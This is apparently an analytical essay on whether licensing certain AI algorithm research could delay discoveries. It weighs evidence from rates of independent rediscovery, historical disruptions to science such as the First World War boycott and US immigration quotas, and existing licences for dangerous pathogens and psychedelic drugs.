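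Whitty suggests that mathematics allows more precise comparisons, because a theorem is a definite thing. Even in mathematics, though, independent discoveries often match only roughly. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem in 1954 about how much can flow through a network, such as pipes or railway lines. Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in Bratislava in 1956. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a founding result about which problems are hard for computers. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found something "roughly equivalent" at about the same time.

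Independence is just as hard to establish from the record. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) trained a computer model on the citations among more than 55 million papers to measure how sharply each paper broke with earlier work. They then examined the ten papers on which their measure and an older one disagreed most. All ten involved simultaneous breakthroughs, but the researchers use that term both for independent discoverers who reached the same result and for authors who published one breakthrough in two papers. Counting every such pair as a multiple discovery would therefore sometimes count the same people twice.

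These faults mostly make multiple discoveries look more common than they are. Publication has the opposite effect, because it keeps others from making the same discovery later.

### Long gaps

Discoveries of the same thing can be several decades apart only if the first fails to spread. *Re-inventing Willis* lists mathematical models that scientists found, overlooked and found again. Udny Yule published one in 1925, and Enrico Fermi worked it out afresh in 1949. In 1965 Price described a regularity in how often scientists cite papers, and two others rediscovered it separately in 1997 and 1998.

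The gap was even longer in group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved the theorem now named after them. Most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870. Peter Cameron, a mathematician whom Whitty quotes, suggests that nobody had pursued Jordan's result because it wasn't much use until mathematicians had nearly finished classifying the basic types of group.

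The same theorem had one gap of 109 years and another of less than a year, and the difference seems to have been how many people wanted it. The long gaps show that an idea can be available for decades without anyone noticing, but they are limited evidence because most of them concern unfunded ideas that few people were looking for.

### Counting repeats in a whole population

Better evidence comes from researchers who started with a whole population of scientists, papers or patents and counted the repeats in it. The economist Matt Clancy reviews these counts in *How common is independent discovery?*

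In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether someone else had ever published a result they were working towards. Of these, 63% said this had happened to them at least once, and 16% said more than once. Only 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy estimates that the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%, assuming that people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed.

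A 2.5% risk per project is enough to produce the 63%, so the 63% supports Merton less strongly than it seems to. Someone who does forty projects at that risk has a 64% chance of losing at least one race. The 2.5% may be somewhat low, since a scientist who had lost a race and dropped the work would not have counted it as a current project.

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished the same work before either had published. They found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer from 1999 to 2017. Their data cover nearly all the work in this one field, but they leave out any team that gave up before depositing a structure, and Hill and Stein counted closely related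 proteins as the same.

Painter and colleagues (2020) searched articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms new to the field, on the theory that a new term often signals an idea borrowed from another field. Of 3,488 new terms that appeared again in later years, 197 (5.6%) had entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Some of these papers shared authors, so Clancy guesses that the true rate of independent discovery was 2–3%. Two authors can also adopt the same term for different purposes.

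Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers, for pairs that other scientists habitually cite side by side in the same bracket. He found 10,927 pairs, or fewer than four for every 10,000 papers. This ratio can't show how often discoveries are made more than once, because his method works only for papers with enough citations and enough full-text articles citing both, and nobody knows how many papers qualify. INSEAD Knowledge lists four measures of how similar the papers in each pair are, including the number of months between publications. But scientists mainly cite papers together in this way when the results came out close together, so the collection is bound to underrepresent long gaps.

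Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of them involved independent invention, they equal only about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years.

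That is a hundredth of the rate in the academic counts and probably far too low. An interference needs two inventors who both apply for a patent at nearly the same time, and anyone who hears that a competitor has already applied has little reason to apply too. A different measure gives a higher figure. Between 2008 and 2017, patent examiners cited about 14% of a sample of 1.4 million patents as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Clancy estimates from this that later inventors reinvented at most 8% of patents over a decade, or about 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this estimate because some of those applicants had copied the earlier invention, while other people who could have reinvented it looked it up and stopped.

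The academic figures are surprisingly close, at 2–3%. But they all measure second discoveries made soon after the first, before publication ended the search. They provide little direct evidence of what would have happened if the search had continued for another ten or twenty years.

### From being beaten to being replaced

Clancy uses a simple calculation to estimate how likely an abandoned idea is to stay unpublished. Suppose a project takes a year, and in that year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else publishes the idea first. If the researcher gives up and the chance stays at 2–3% in every later year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after twenty years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If projects take two years and the same 2–3% risk is spread over both, the figure rises to 74–82%.

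He contrasts this with an important idea, for which he supposes a yearly chance of 10%. Then the probability that nobody finds it in twenty years is only 12%. The 10% is an illustration and does not come from any of the counts. The table extends his calculation to shorter periods and higher rates:

| Chance of rediscovery each year | Nobody has found it after 5 years | Nobody has found it after 20 years | Time until rediscovery is as likely as not |
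|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | 1 year |
| 75% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 6 months |

If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, it will very likely be rediscovered eventually, but there is a 59% chance that this won't have happened after five years. Scher and colleagues thought a pause of about that length might reduce the risks of AI substantially. The futility argument requires others to find the idea within months, so the yearly chance has to be well over half. Researchers working on such a problem would have to expect someone else to solve it first more often than not.

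The calculation also removes only one discoverer and leaves everyone else working. If the groups search independently at a steady rate, as in the waiting-time model, a licence that removed 80% of the remaining groups would reduce a 10% yearly chance of discovery to about 2%.

Clancy raises two doubts about his own method. First, the yearly chance of rediscovery may not stay constant. It could rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they lose interest and move on. Second, and more seriously, the average may hide large differences between ideas. If nobody else is looking for 95% of ideas, and the other 5% have a 50% yearly chance of rediscovery, the average is 2.5%, as in the surveys. Almost all of the 5% would then be rediscovered within a few years, and the rest never would. If the 5% are the ideas that matter, the surveys are compatible with the futility argument.

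### Important ideas draw more searchers

There is good evidence that more important problems attract more research groups, and the cleanest again comes from proteins. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they started work, such as how much others had written about the protein and whether it occurs in humans. The proteins with the highest predicted citations attracted the most research groups. In their main data, the most popular cluster of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Because the prediction uses only earlier information, the extra groups can't have caused the high predicted citations.

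If an ordinary idea has a 2.5% chance of rediscovery each year, as the earlier figures suggest, and the rate rises in proportion to the number of submissions, an idea 50 times as popular would have an even chance of rediscovery within about seven months. This is only a rough upper limit on the rate, since many of those submissions must have been about different proteins in the cluster or have come from later work on the same one. Still, it shows that the most sought-after ideas in a field could be rediscovered fast enough for the futility argument to hold, even though the average idea is rediscovered far too slowly.

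Other, weaker evidence also suggests that more important discoveries are more likely to be made more than once. Protein papers with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in their first five years, against 17 for the rest, a modest difference. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to report that somebody had anticipated them, even after he allowed for how many papers they had written. Patent examiners used valuable patents more often than ordinary ones as grounds for rejecting later applications. More than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine by the time INSEAD Knowledge published Bikard's article.

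Li and colleagues go further and argue that breakthroughs in general are made more than once. They use the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier papers it built on. They selected 12,564 papers with high scores and at least 100 citations each, and counted those that had displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. In one of their examples, Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA and Franklin and Gosling's both displaced an incorrect model by Pauling and Corey.

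This is weaker evidence than the protein study. Two papers can displace the same predecessor with different ideas, years apart, and whoever wrote the second may have read the first. The DNA case is a poor example of independence, since Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. Kim and colleagues also show that the index is least reliable for simultaneous discoveries. If one of two twin papers cites the other, that single citation can move its score from the maximum to the minimum, and the index then misses the breakthrough. Li and colleagues themselves write that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen. A policy meant to delay breakthroughs only requires that their timing can be changed.

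### Where a major AI algorithm would fall

Every company that trains large AI systems wants to use less compute, so the goal is very visible. The evidence from proteins and patents suggests that such a goal should attract many people to work on it, and that the average rate of 2–3% is a poor basis for predicting how soon one of them will succeed.

A company that has missed a competitor's discovery can make up for it with any method that saves as much compute. Strict counts of multiple discoveries leave out such substitutes, so they understate how easily others could replace a lost algorithm. Li and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts two papers together if they supersede the same earlier work. That is too loose for measuring multiple discovery, but it is closer to what matters for a licence. It provides no estimate of the delay, however, because papers that share a predecessor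 may be decades apart.

The two examples from the mathematics of computing also support the argument that licensing is futile. People on both sides of the Atlantic wanted to know how to move goods through networks, and Kotzig's version of the theorem came two years after Ford and Fulkerson's. Levin's result came at about the same time as Cook's. Kotzig and Levin both worked behind the Iron Curtain, where an American licence would not have applied. But these are only two cases, and Whitty chose them because each discovery was made more than once.

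Whitty also suggests that even a well-known goal may have few people pursuing it if reaching it takes "big machinery", meaning long and difficult bodies of theory that only a few specialists can use. In 1998 a student named Tom Fowler used such methods to prove a well-known conjecture about graphs. Whitty thinks there was very little chance that anyone else would have proved it that year, although the conjecture had been public since 1977. An AI method that proves useful only in experiments on thousands of chips may be similar, because many people would want the result but only a handful of groups would be equipped to find it.

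Clancy thinks discovery is most fragile for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people work on them, so if one gives up, another may not succeed for a very long time, and yet the consequences can be large. An AI algorithm could be one of these ideas if it came from a line of work that most of the field considered unpromising. Byrnes's brain-like learning algorithm might be an example, since most of the money in AI goes into other kinds of system. Removing even a few researchers from such a line of work could delay the result by decades.

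Small improvements may be less likely to be rediscovered. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow back in much the same shape, though its branches and twigs might not. If better training comes from hundreds of minor adjustments, most of them are twigs, and nobody would rediscover a given one soon. But losing one adjustment matters little, and different ones may work as well. A licence would slow the rate at which people find adjustments of any kind, and counting repeat discoveries can't measure that effect.

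A licensing authority can't recognise an overlooked idea any better than researchers can. If it restricts only methods that already look dangerous, it will mostly restrict those that many groups are pursuing, where it can expect to delay discovery the least. To restrict the ideas that would take others longest to find, it would have to license whole areas of research, including much work that would never have mattered.

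## What happened when research communities shrank or were cut off

Counts of repeated discoveries come from intact research communities. Wars, immigration laws and deaths have sometimes removed members of a community or cut it off from outside publications, and economists have used these events as natural experiments.

In a *natural experiment*, an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Economists compare the affected people, before and after the event, with a similar group that the event didn't affect. If the two groups were following the same trend beforehand, the event is the most likely cause of any gap that opens afterwards. If the futility argument is right, that gap should be small and soon close, because other people should quickly make the missing discoveries.

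### The First World War

Before 1914, German, British, French and American scientists read one another's journals and met at the same congresses. The war split them into two camps, and Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on each journal issue to work out how long it had taken to arrive. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. It was not until 1927 that it arrived almost as quickly as before the war.

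Scientists largely stopped citing the other camp's new work, whose share of their references to recent research fell by about 85% relative to work from their own country. They kept citing the enemy's prewar papers, so they had probably not seen the newer ones, rather than ignoring them out of spite. Scientists in neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden did not cut their citations of foreign work in this way. Evidently, the camps did not stay informed about each other's research even though neutral scientists were reading both.

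The two camps also began to work on different things. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using a statistical method that links words used in similar contexts. After 1914, titles from opposite camps became less alike by about half a standard deviation, relative to titles from the same country. Leaving out the chemists, who did much of the weapons research, hardly changed the result. If the next step in each field had been obvious to everyone, the camps' work should have stayed more alike. But titles only show what most people were working on, and both camps could still have found the few ideas that mattered most.

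Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on the other camp's best work with scientists who had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to top research were to work from the other camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative to the biologists. Italian physicists had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that had used only top research from home.

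War can disrupt science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested their result. It held when they allowed for each country's war deaths, left out chemistry and counted only papers in journals from the scientist's own camp. They also found a similar drop when they compared fields within the United States, where no battles took place, though this comparison is less certain because it covers only 11 fields. The affected scientists had still not caught up in 1930, three years after German journals began arriving almost normally. Either losing contact does lasting damage, or the comparison also reflects some other difference between the fields.

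A group working at two-thirds of its usual speed needs fifteen years to do ten years' work. If papers are a fair measure of progress, American biochemists would have finished that work five years late, although nobody had forbidden them to do research. That delay is much longer than it should be if the futility argument is right. But German biochemists had the missing results all along, so the discoveries themselves may have come no later. The Americans were delayed because they lost access to other people's discoveries, like the outsiders in the chain-of-ideas model.

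Most of the damage came from losing a small number of papers. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's most-cited 1% of research suffered about twice the decline of those who had relied on its top 3%. This suggests that a licensing authority could slow outsiders considerably by withholding a few results. But it would have to recognise those results before publication, whereas Iaria and colleagues identified them from almost a century of later citations.

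The affected scientists also became less likely to write a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. The estimated drop was as large as the whole prewar rate. But the estimate is rough because such papers were very rare, with only 234 nominees among the 8,734 scientists. Someone in the other camp may have made the discoveries that these scientists missed.

### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet and Western mathematicians worked largely apart for about seventy years. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how the separation hardened in 1936, when a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost exclusively in Russian and within the Soviet Union. They needed special permission to publish abroad,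 and the authorities opened their letters from other countries.

American and Soviet mathematicians came to specialise in very different subjects. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran attributed much of this to chance. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built a school in Moscow that had no American counterpart, so Americans did far less work in its subjects than the size of their community would suggest. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds in the United States, and nobody in the Soviet Union replicated that body of work.

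Clancy repeats a story that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990. Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. This is a better example of a long gap than the forgotten results that nobody was looking for, because Diaconis and the people he asked were capable and interested.

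These examples are selected, however, and Cook and Levin's work is a counterexample. Some of the gaps also had causes other than isolation. Soviet institutions had little money for fields that needed equipment, such as computer science, and statistics was politically dangerous because it meant handling sensitive data.

If each side had missed a great deal, progress should have been rapid once they could talk freely. NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), a summary of the same research, reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse and about 30% of them settled in the United States. American mathematicians began to cite Soviet papers much more often. But the Americans whose work overlapped most with the newcomers' published less than before and became less likely to write an outstanding paper. The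 newcomers' papers roughly made up for this loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics had grown much.

This gives the futility argument some support, since it suggests that the missing Soviet results had not held American mathematics back very much. But university posts and journal space were limited, so newcomers may have displaced other people. In that case, total output could hardly have risen, however valuable the Soviet results were. The number of posts would also have determined the size of the research pool, so a licence that excluded some mathematicians but let others take over their jobs might have little effect.

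Where no such limit applied, newcomers seem to have added more. *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014) reports Petra Moser's estimate that American patents rose by 31% after 1933 in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés also attracted new researchers to those fields, and these researchers went on to train others.

### The American immigration quotas

In 1921 and 1924, the United States limited immigration from each country, and the limits fell most heavily on eastern and southern Europe and on Asia. Professors and students were exempt, but many of them stayed away too. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) estimates that by 1956 the country had 1,164 fewer scientists from eastern and southern Europe than it would otherwise have had.

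One study sorted American physical scientists into 646 fields and identified the 332 where researchers based in eastern and southern Europe had been active before the US immigration quotas. After 1924, American scientists obtained about 30% fewer patents in those fields, relative to the others. The gap became clear around 1930 and lasted into the 1950s. Patenting in the affected fields still grew to about five times its earlier yearly rate, but in the other fields it grew to more than nine times.

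American-born scientists did not fill the gap by moving into the affected fields or doing more in them. Moser and colleagues found about 18% fewer scientists in those fields than they would have expected from the trend elsewhere, and each scientist produced about 48% fewer patents. Scientists who had been in the country before the quotas now faced less competition for jobs and laboratories, but even they patented about 10% less than their counterparts in other fields.

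Moser and colleagues think these scientists had lost people to work with. They give the example of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian-born mathematician famous for his many collaborations. The United States refused him a re-entry visa in 1954 and kept him out until 1963. American scientists made up 60% of his new co-authors before his exclusion and only 24% during it.

The estimated effect is suspiciously large. About 568 of the missing scientists were physical scientists, equal to 1.4% of the physical scientists in the data. Their own missing patents account for about 6% of the total loss, so each of them would have had to add about fifteen times as much to other people's output as to their own. If all 568 would have joined the affected fields, and those fields had half the physical scientists, the duplication exponent would have to be above 10 for their absence to explain a 30% drop. Erdil and colleagues'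 highest central estimate for any field was 2.1.

The loss of ordinary workers, whom the same quotas also kept out, probably contributed too. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) find that this loss reduced patenting by 11% among inventors and by 15% at the county level. Firms that relied on large workforces lost the most. Canada had no such quotas, and Canadian scientists showed no comparable decline in the affected fields, which is evidence that those fields were not simply running out of ideas. But the data include fewer than 2,600 scientists in Canada across all disciplines, so many fields may have had few Canadian patents to lose.

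Cornejo-Costas and Morrison looked instead at which American counties and technologies the quotas affected most. They also found a sharp decline in patenting, including in breakthroughs. This makes it more likely that the quotas harmed invention, but it does not separate the effect of missing scientists from the effect of missing workers.

Some of the missing scientists continued their work elsewhere. The number of Jewish scientists from eastern and southern Europe who moved to Palestine rose from 1.4 a year in the 1910s to 8.8 a year in the early 1920s. The world therefore lost fewer researchers than America did, as would happen if a licence requirement drove researchers abroad. American patents can't show whether people in other countries made the inventions that America missed.

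### Leading scientists who died or left

The early death of a leading scientist allows a cleaner comparison, because it is rarely related to how promising the field is. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracked the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

This measures only the loss to people who worked with the dead scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the whole field to see whether others filled the gap. After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but other researchers published markedly more there. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

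Others did fill the gap, and this is the best support for the futility argument. The newcomers did not necessarily make the discoveries the star would have made, but a substitute discovery can be just as useful to an AI company. A government that kept a few brilliant people out of AI research might therefore achieve very little.

But the newcomers were free to enter, whereas a licence that covered the whole field could exclude both them and the people they would have replaced.

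The effects of losing researchers may also take time to appear. Borjas and Doran describe two studies by Fabian Waldinger of scientists Germany lost in the Nazi era. Colleagues who stayed did not become less productive, but doctoral students who lost their supervisors did. If that is typical, a smaller pool of researchers might make little difference at first but slow research more later, when those students would have been leading it.

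### Publishing patent applications earlier

Before 2000, the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. In 2000 it began publishing most applications 18 months after filing. A ban on publishing research would reverse this kind of change, so the effects of the change are a rough guide to what a ban might do.

Clancy reviews a study by Lück and colleagues (2020), who compared applications from just before and just after the change. Because of earlier publication, 5–15% fewer later applications conflicted with a pending one. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work because they didn't know somebody else had already done it. But most of the overlap continued, so secrecy was not its main cause.

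This complicates the use of multiple discoveries as evidence. If licensed laboratories stopped publishing, more outsiders would redo their work, and historians would later record more repeated discoveries. That increase would not prove that licensing is futile, because the outsiders would be making the discoveries later than they could otherwise have read about them.

Publication also affects what people build next. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, compares American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The change in American law brought publication of the American patents forward by about two years and did not affect the European ones. Later inventors then cited the American patents sooner and more often, which is direct evidence that publication speeds up diffusion. But citations don't show how much earlier the later inventions appeared,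 and inventors could already learn about some unpublished applications from products, papers and former employees.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The war, the Iron Curtain and the quotas affected whole fields at once. Requiring a licence for certain kinds of algorithmic research would leave people free to work on and read about neighbouring problems, and they might find another way to the same result. A narrow licensing requirement could therefore cause much smaller losses than the third or so lost in American biochemistry and in the fields affected by the quotas.

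Distance and slow post also accounted for much of the wartime delay, and a licensing authority today could not rely on them. Anyone can now download a paper or a program within minutes of its release. To cause anything like the 500-day delay of 1917, an authority would have to stop results from leaving the laboratory, because a single leak could reach everyone. Iaria and colleagues note that research has become much easier to obtain since then, and that the main difficulty now is finding the important papers among millions. Once an important result was out, a licence would do little to make it harder to find.

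AI companies also have more to gain from rebuilding a missing result than a university scientist did in 1920. They can hire people and buy computers to look for it, whereas American biochemists had to wait for their journals. Even a complete ban on sharing might delay a rich company less than the wait for journals delayed those biochemists.

Most of these economists counted papers or patents by particular people or in one country. Their figures are directly relevant to a licence meant to keep a rival behind, because they show that people who lose colleagues or access to publications can lose years of progress. But the figures don't measure when the first person in the world would find a dangerous algorithm, which someone trying to stop it from existing anywhere would need to know. The mathematicians offer the closest evidence on that question, because the two sides of the Iron Curtain were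 largely isolated from each other. Some results took decades to appear on the other side, while Cook's and Levin's appeared on opposite sides at about the same time.

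## What existing research licences did to the work they covered

Some governments deliberately restrict particular kinds of research, unlike the wars and immigration quotas that disrupted science as a side effect. A scientist in the United States needs permission to keep anthrax or to give a volunteer LSD, and one in Britain needs a licence to experiment on a human embryo. These rules are the closest existing equivalents of a licence for algorithmic research. They could delay discoveries by driving researchers out, slowing down those who stay, or making it harder to share, and the evidence differs for each.

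### Dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone and received them. As Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*, no law prevented him from acquiring them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress then ordered the health department to list the pathogens and toxins most dangerous to the public, known as "select agents". From 1997, laboratories that sent or received them had to register. After anthrax spores sent through the US mail killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed a select agent.

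A US laboratory that wants to work with a listed pathogen or toxin must now register, accept inspections and show that each person with access has a legitimate need. Those people submit fingerprints, and the Attorney General checks whether they are in a barred category, such as convicted criminals or citizens of countries that support terrorism. At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval. Few working scientists are likely to be barred, so any effect on research probably came mainly from the work and expense of complying.

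Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for that effect in the published papers on anthrax and Ebola. For comparison they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after 2002, and new scientists entered the field. But the government was also spending much more on this research, and each paper cost far more than before:

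| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* papers became more expensive too, and the select-agent rules can't have been the reason. If the same general rise in cost affected all three, a further increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola remains to be explained.

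Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research people were doing, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment experiments. The extra money may itself have reduced the number of papers per dollar. If a field's funding rises tenfold and papers follow Jones's equation with a duplication exponent of 0.4, output rises only two and a half times. Each paper then costs four times as much, even without regulation.

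Interviews give a better idea of how the rules affected daily work. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that laboratories were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. Scientists had to record precise volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same room. Some told her that their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said that she had waited about a month for clearance in 1998, while newcomers now waited six to nine months. The Army's additional rules caused some of that wait.

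Waiting for clearance delays a new researcher only once, by at most nine months on Hensley's figures. Paperwork slows research throughout a project, and if it halves the speed, a ten-year programme finishes ten years late. If the researchers who complained to Casman were typical, paperwork would matter far more than the wait for clearance. But people who feel strongly about paperwork may exaggerate its effect, and the rise in the cost per paper isn't enough to confirm their estimate.

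There is less evidence that the rules drove scientists away. At least two prominent scientists announced that they would stop working with select agents rather than comply. Dias and colleagues found that newcomers outnumbered the scientists who left, although many newcomers soon left too, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some of those who left soon after joining may have been graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. More institutions took part than before, and a few big ones did not come to dominate the field, even though compliance was expensive.

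The rules made it harder to share samples. Wilkie reports in *Today's World* that Nancy Connell had $3 million from the Department of Defense to study anthrax infection but waited nearly three years for the strain she needed. Hensley had been trying for nine months to get a virus from a German institute. In a survey in 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate.

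The rules' effect on collaboration overall is less clear. American scientists wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues after 2002, but more Ebola papers. The fall was in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, where one would expect the rules to have the least effect. Either caution went beyond what the law required, or something else caused the fall. The rules restricted the movement of samples but not of results, so scientists abroad could still read the growing number of American papers. A licence that limited publication would have kept those papers from them.

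Casadevall and Relman (2010), in *Microbial threat lists*, argue that such lists hinder research on defences and so could leave people more vulnerable to attacks and epidemics. Imperiale and Casadevall (2011), in the editorial *Bioterrorism*, write that American oversight of the life sciences left discovery "limited only by intellectual and fiscal resources". These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because regulation that makes each experiment more expensive slows research when money is limited, and after 2001 the government kept the field growing by paying more. Wealthy AI companies could also pay more, so a licence that only added expense would probably delay them very little, though it might stop a university laboratory.

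### Psychedelic drugs and cannabis

Doctors gave LSD to more than 40,000 people between 1950 and 1965, according to *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency*, mostly hoping to treat conditions such as alcoholism or to understand psychosis. In 1970 the United States placed LSD in Schedule I, the most restricted category of drug. American research on LSD as an aid to psychotherapy ended in 1976, and few papers on psychedelics appeared for decades afterwards, which makes it look as though regulation destroyed the field.

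But most of the American projects had stopped before 1970. Oram (2016), in *Prohibited or regulated?*, traces the decline to rules on drug trials that took effect in 1963, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Anyone who sponsored a trial now had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a research plan and data on the drug's safety and manufacture. Sandoz, the manufacturer of LSD, sponsored 17 investigators at first and about 70 by 1966. In April of that year it withdrew, citing the controversy over recreational use. The FDA and two other agencies let a dozen investigators keep their supplies while they applied for permission themselves, but the number of projects fell to nine.

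The biggest fall in LSD research came four years before Schedule I, when Sandoz stopped supplying the drug. The trial rules had made researchers more dependent on the company. Harold Abramson, a psychiatrist who had worked with LSD for over ten years, tried to become his own sponsor, but he needed chemical and manufacturing data that only Sandoz had. Sandoz refused to provide them, and the FDA eventually terminated his application, although no official had decided that he was unqualified to study LSD. A licensing authority for algorithms could exclude small groups in the same way if it demanded safety tests that only the largest companies could perform.

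Schedule I then added a second approval by requiring researchers to register with the Attorney General. Once the health secretary had recommended a project, the Attorney General could refuse to register the researcher only on narrow grounds, such as a conviction for a serious drug offence. Oram thinks it is hard to tell whether this made any difference. In a 1972 survey of magazine readers interested in psychedelics, 81% called government red tape a large obstacle to research. FDA officials replied that they received few applications, and that plenty of researchers were studying marijuana, which was in the same schedule.

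Trials with proper control groups also discouraged people by failing to confirm the striking early claims for LSD therapy. Hall (2021), in *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, lists this among the causes, along with the trial rules, Sandoz's withdrawal, prohibition and the drug industry's lack of interest. Many investigators of the 1960s had also fallen short of the new scientific standards, according to *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)* (2018). The surviving studies were better designed, so the fall in the number of projects overstates how much useful research disappeared.

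The case against Schedule 1, the British equivalent, is stronger because it comes from a scientist who has dealt with it. Nutt (2015), in *Illegal Drugs Laws*, says a licence takes about a year and costs around £5,000, including extra security and police checks. That is a small sum for a clinical trial. His main complaint is that every site needs its own licence, and only four British hospitals had one. Import licences lasted eight weeks and often expired before the university and the supplier had finished their contracts. His group was on its third licence for a cannabis placebo and still had not received any.

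Nutt estimates that these hurdles add several years to a project and make it about ten times as expensive. The tenfold figure is best treated as a rough guess, because he campaigns to relax the law and doesn't show how he arrived at it. He also points out that every British hospital is allowed to hold heroin, a more dangerous drug than LSD, because it is in Schedule 2. Danger can't explain why heroin is easier to hold, although hospitals also have an everyday use for strong opioids and none for LSD.

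He also describes a licence requirement that directly ended a project. His group was developing compounds similar to MDMA (ecstasy) to treat the involuntary movements of Parkinson's disease. When shops began to sell related compounds for recreation, the British government banned a group of chemicals so broad that it included his, though it was not trying to prevent Parkinson's research. The research stopped because some of the sites involved could not afford licences. Restrictions on algorithms could easily be too broad in the same way, since a method that makes a dangerous system cheaper to train may do the same for a harmless one.

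Psychedelic research eventually recovered while the drugs were still in Schedule I. In the early 1990s Rick Strassman, at the University of New Mexico, obtained permission to give volunteers the hallucinogen DMT. His case study, *Human hallucinogenic drug research in the United States* (1991), calls the regulatory hurdles "daunting" but argues that a persistent applicant could clear them. If so, many researchers may have stayed away because they expected an ordeal, not because they had been refused. Nora Volkow, director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, makes much the same point in R Street Institute's *How a Drug’s Schedule I Status Restricts Research*. Counting rejected applications would therefore leave out researchers who were deterred from applying.

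Cannabis research grew even faster under the same restrictions. Filter's *Over 4,000 Cannabis Studies Published in 2025, Amid Rescheduling Wait* reports an advocacy group's count showing that more than 90% of all papers on the drug had appeared since 2002. Filter's *Cannabis Research Has Rocketed in Recent Years, Despite Prohibition* notes that private and government funding had risen greatly. This suggests that money can overcome much regulation. But many of the papers cover topics such as tourism or teenagers' cannabis use after legalisation, which researchers could study without a licence because they never handled the drug. The total can't show how many clinical trials the law prevented.

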